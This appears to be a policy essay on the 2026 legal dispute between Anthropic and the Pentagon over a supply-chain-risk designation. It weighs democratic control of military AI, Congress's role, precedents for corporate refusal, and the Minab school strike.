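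The courts' most important disagreement for democracy is about the government's motive, because a government that punishes a supplier for criticising it in public deprives voters of an informed critic. The majority pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing government work. The Pentagon acted only after the company rejected the contract term, according to the passages in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Lin pointed out that Anthropic had restricted these uses for two years without alarming anyone. She also quoted a memo in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Both courts may be partly right. It seems the break would not have happened without the refusal, but the memo is good evidence that public criticism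 made the punishment harsher.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The full court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably rehear the case. Meanwhile, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but Lin's ruling rejects the wider boycott. Lin also held that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, so the courts differ over how it may treat a company that refuses, not over whether it must buy from one.

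### The government's case

America First Policy Institute's *Big Tech wants the final say in national security. That’s a problem* argues that public officials should make decisions about military technology, mainly because voters can remove a president and Congress can stop funding a war, but neither can vote Amodei out of his job. The majority on the Washington appeals court agreed that it is the president and the defence secretary "who must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

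A ban on "mass" surveillance also poses a practical problem, because it does not specify how many people must be watched for surveillance to count as "mass," and somebody has to decide. According to Michael, Anthropic suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. An officer with minutes to stop an attack cannot wait for a company's lawyers. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any broader role in operations, but this arrangement would still have let a private firm decide in the cases where its limits mattered most.

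Anthropic's warnings about AI strengthen the government's position. In January 2026, Amodei compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI is that dangerous, the state has a strong claim to control it, and few people would let a company that builds warheads set the conditions for their use. But the nuclear precedent supports control by law more than control by a defence secretary, because Congress put civilians in charge of fissile material.

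"All lawful uses" is also a weaker limit than it sounds, because the executive's own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful. A contract with that limit would not have stopped the government from collecting phone records in bulk while its secret interpretation of the Patriot Act stood.

The accountability argument justifies only part of what the government did. After Lin's ruling, Thayer (2026) conceded in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, and objected only to a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses. That is a good reason for the government to buy from another supplier, but it does not explain why a contractor that makes boots for the army should have to stop using Claude for its accounts, as Hegseth demanded in his post. The government's lawyers later abandoned that position, telling the California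 court that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

### The company's case

Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he later said that AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes. He claimed only that Anthropic could decide what to sell. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer said in court that the government can decline to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs.

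Anthropic gave different reasons for its two refusals. On autonomous weapons, it argued that Claude was not reliable enough. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable. On this view, Anthropic resembles a manufacturer that certifies a crane for ten tonnes but leaves the builders to decide what to build.

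The reliability argument is persuasive about the facts, since Anthropic knows how Claude fails better than most of its customers do. But Dahl's point about nuclear strategy applies too. If an autonomous defence system would wrongly fire on one civilian boat in 10,000 but would save a ship that human gunners would lose, engineers have no special authority to decide whether to accept that risk. The argument is therefore better used as a warning that officials should have to answer than as grounds for a permanent ban.

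Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance would apply even if Claude made no mistakes. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing from data brokers without a warrant. Analysts working through these records by hand could study only a few people closely, but a model could combine them into profiles of almost everyone. Anthropic argued that existing law was not written for this, so a use could be legal simply because legislators had never considered it.

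The government could reply that legislators considered part of the problem and left it legal for agencies to buy such data, so Anthropic was imposing a rule that elected politicians had not adopted. In April 2024, the House of Representatives voted 219–199 to stop agencies from buying the data without a court's approval, but the Senate never voted on the bill. This reply has some force, but the Senate's inaction is weak evidence that it wanted AI profiles of the whole population. Someone who believes that people have rights a majority cannot override would add that even a clear vote might not make such profiling acceptable.

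### What Congress has done

If neither Hegseth nor Amodei should set these limits, Congress is the obvious alternative. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises generative AI, objected to letting one Cabinet member impose such a decision on everyone. The executive is only one part of a democracy, even in wartime. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no authority to do so without authorisation from Congress.

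Congress has often left the rules on military AI to the Pentagon. A 2023 bill to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons without human control failed to pass, though Congress later adopted a weaker statement of policy. No federal statute bans fully autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Pentagon can change it. In March 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill that would put limits similar to Anthropic's into law. It will lapse in January 2027 if the current Congress doesn't pass it.

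Congress wrote the laws that Hegseth used and attached conditions to them. The defence secretary may exclude a supplier only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and the 2010 law requires notice to congressional committees. According to Lin, Hegseth did not say in his letters to the committees what less intrusive measures he had considered. Legislators therefore could not tell from the letters whether he had met the first condition.

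A statute would have several advantages over a contract. It would bind every supplier, so the Pentagon could not avoid a limit by switching from Claude to Grok. Legislators would have to debate it in public, whereas The Intercept had to sue for records of the Pentagon's dealings with AI companies (Biddle 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). A later Congress could also repeal it. But Congress may act too late or not at all, and a company has to decide what to sell in the meantime.

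### When refusal protects democratic control

Some companies have refused a government in ways that kept the decision in public hands. After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency asked American phone companies for customers' call records. USA Today reported in 2006 that Qwest had refused because the agency would not seek a court's approval. Qwest was asking the government to follow its own procedures. In 2016, Apple refused a court order to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone, and challenged the order openly before a judge. This left the final decision with the courts until the FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case.

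By contrast, when Elon Musk declined Ukraine's request in 2022 to extend his Starlink satellite network to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships, Ukraine had no comparable network to turn to. Musk may have been right that the attack risked a wider war, but one businessman had decided whether an elected government could carry out a particular operation.

These cases suggest that a refusal is compatible with democratic control when the company announces its limits in advance, the government can find another supplier or change the law, and the company obeys or openly contests a lawful order. A refusal replaces democratic control when the company is indispensable, approves operations one by one, or secretly makes its product work badly. By this standard, Anthropic's two limits are mostly compatible with democratic control. Anthropic had published its objections, the Pentagon had other suppliers,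 and voters learned from the dispute about a question that officials had been settling in private negotiations. The suggested phone calls are not compatible, because Anthropic would be approving operations one by one.

The number of suppliers matters a great deal. If only three companies could build a model good enough for military use, and all three refused the same task, they would in effect have banned it. The ban might be wise, but no public body would have made it. A legislature could then reasonably order a company to do the work, or pay for a government model, after a debate and a vote. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act without a debate or a vote, and set a deadline three days away.

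This test applies whether or not the company's reasons are good. People who admire Anthropic's refusal may still want an elected government to be able to go elsewhere or overrule a company that won't let its model help to enforce gun laws or collect taxes from the rich. If so, they should want the government to have the same options with Anthropic.

Private refusal is also an unreliable way to protect privacy. Anthropic had already dropped most of its restrictions at the Pentagon's request. It feared the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, and a company with less money or different owners might have given in. Contractors may be more cautious now. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the Washington ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain, though CCIA is a trade association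 that supported Anthropic in court.

### The Minab strike

A company that sets limits may also be unable to tell whether its customer respects them. The Pentagon was still using Claude when the US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026, the day after Hegseth announced the designation. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Palantir's Maven system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

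Maven reportedly ran on Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and that a human makes the final decision. His claim not to know is plausible, since Lin found that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts and has no technical means of enforcing its terms. The Pentagon's version of Claude gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores. If the Pentagon broke its promise not to spy on Americans, Anthropic might first learn of it from news reports.

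The strike may not have broken Anthropic's rules, which forbid weapons that kill without a human decision. At 1,000 targets in 24 hours, ten officers sharing the work without a break would have had about 14 minutes for each target. That might be enough time to confirm a recommendation, but not to discover that a building on an old map had become a school. A clause requiring a human decision doesn't set standards for that review, but a law on military AI could, such as how recent the intelligence must be.

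Anthropic could check whether the Pentagon follows its terms if the Pentagon let it read the prompts, but that would show military secrets to a private company and bring it closer to the approval role that Hegseth objected to. The congressional armed services committees and the Pentagon's inspector general are better placed to check, because they already handle classified material and answer to the public in ways that Anthropic does not. They would need the system's logs, including Claude's recommendations and how long officers took to approve them. By 26 November, nearly nine months after the war began, the Pentagon had not released its findings on Minab.
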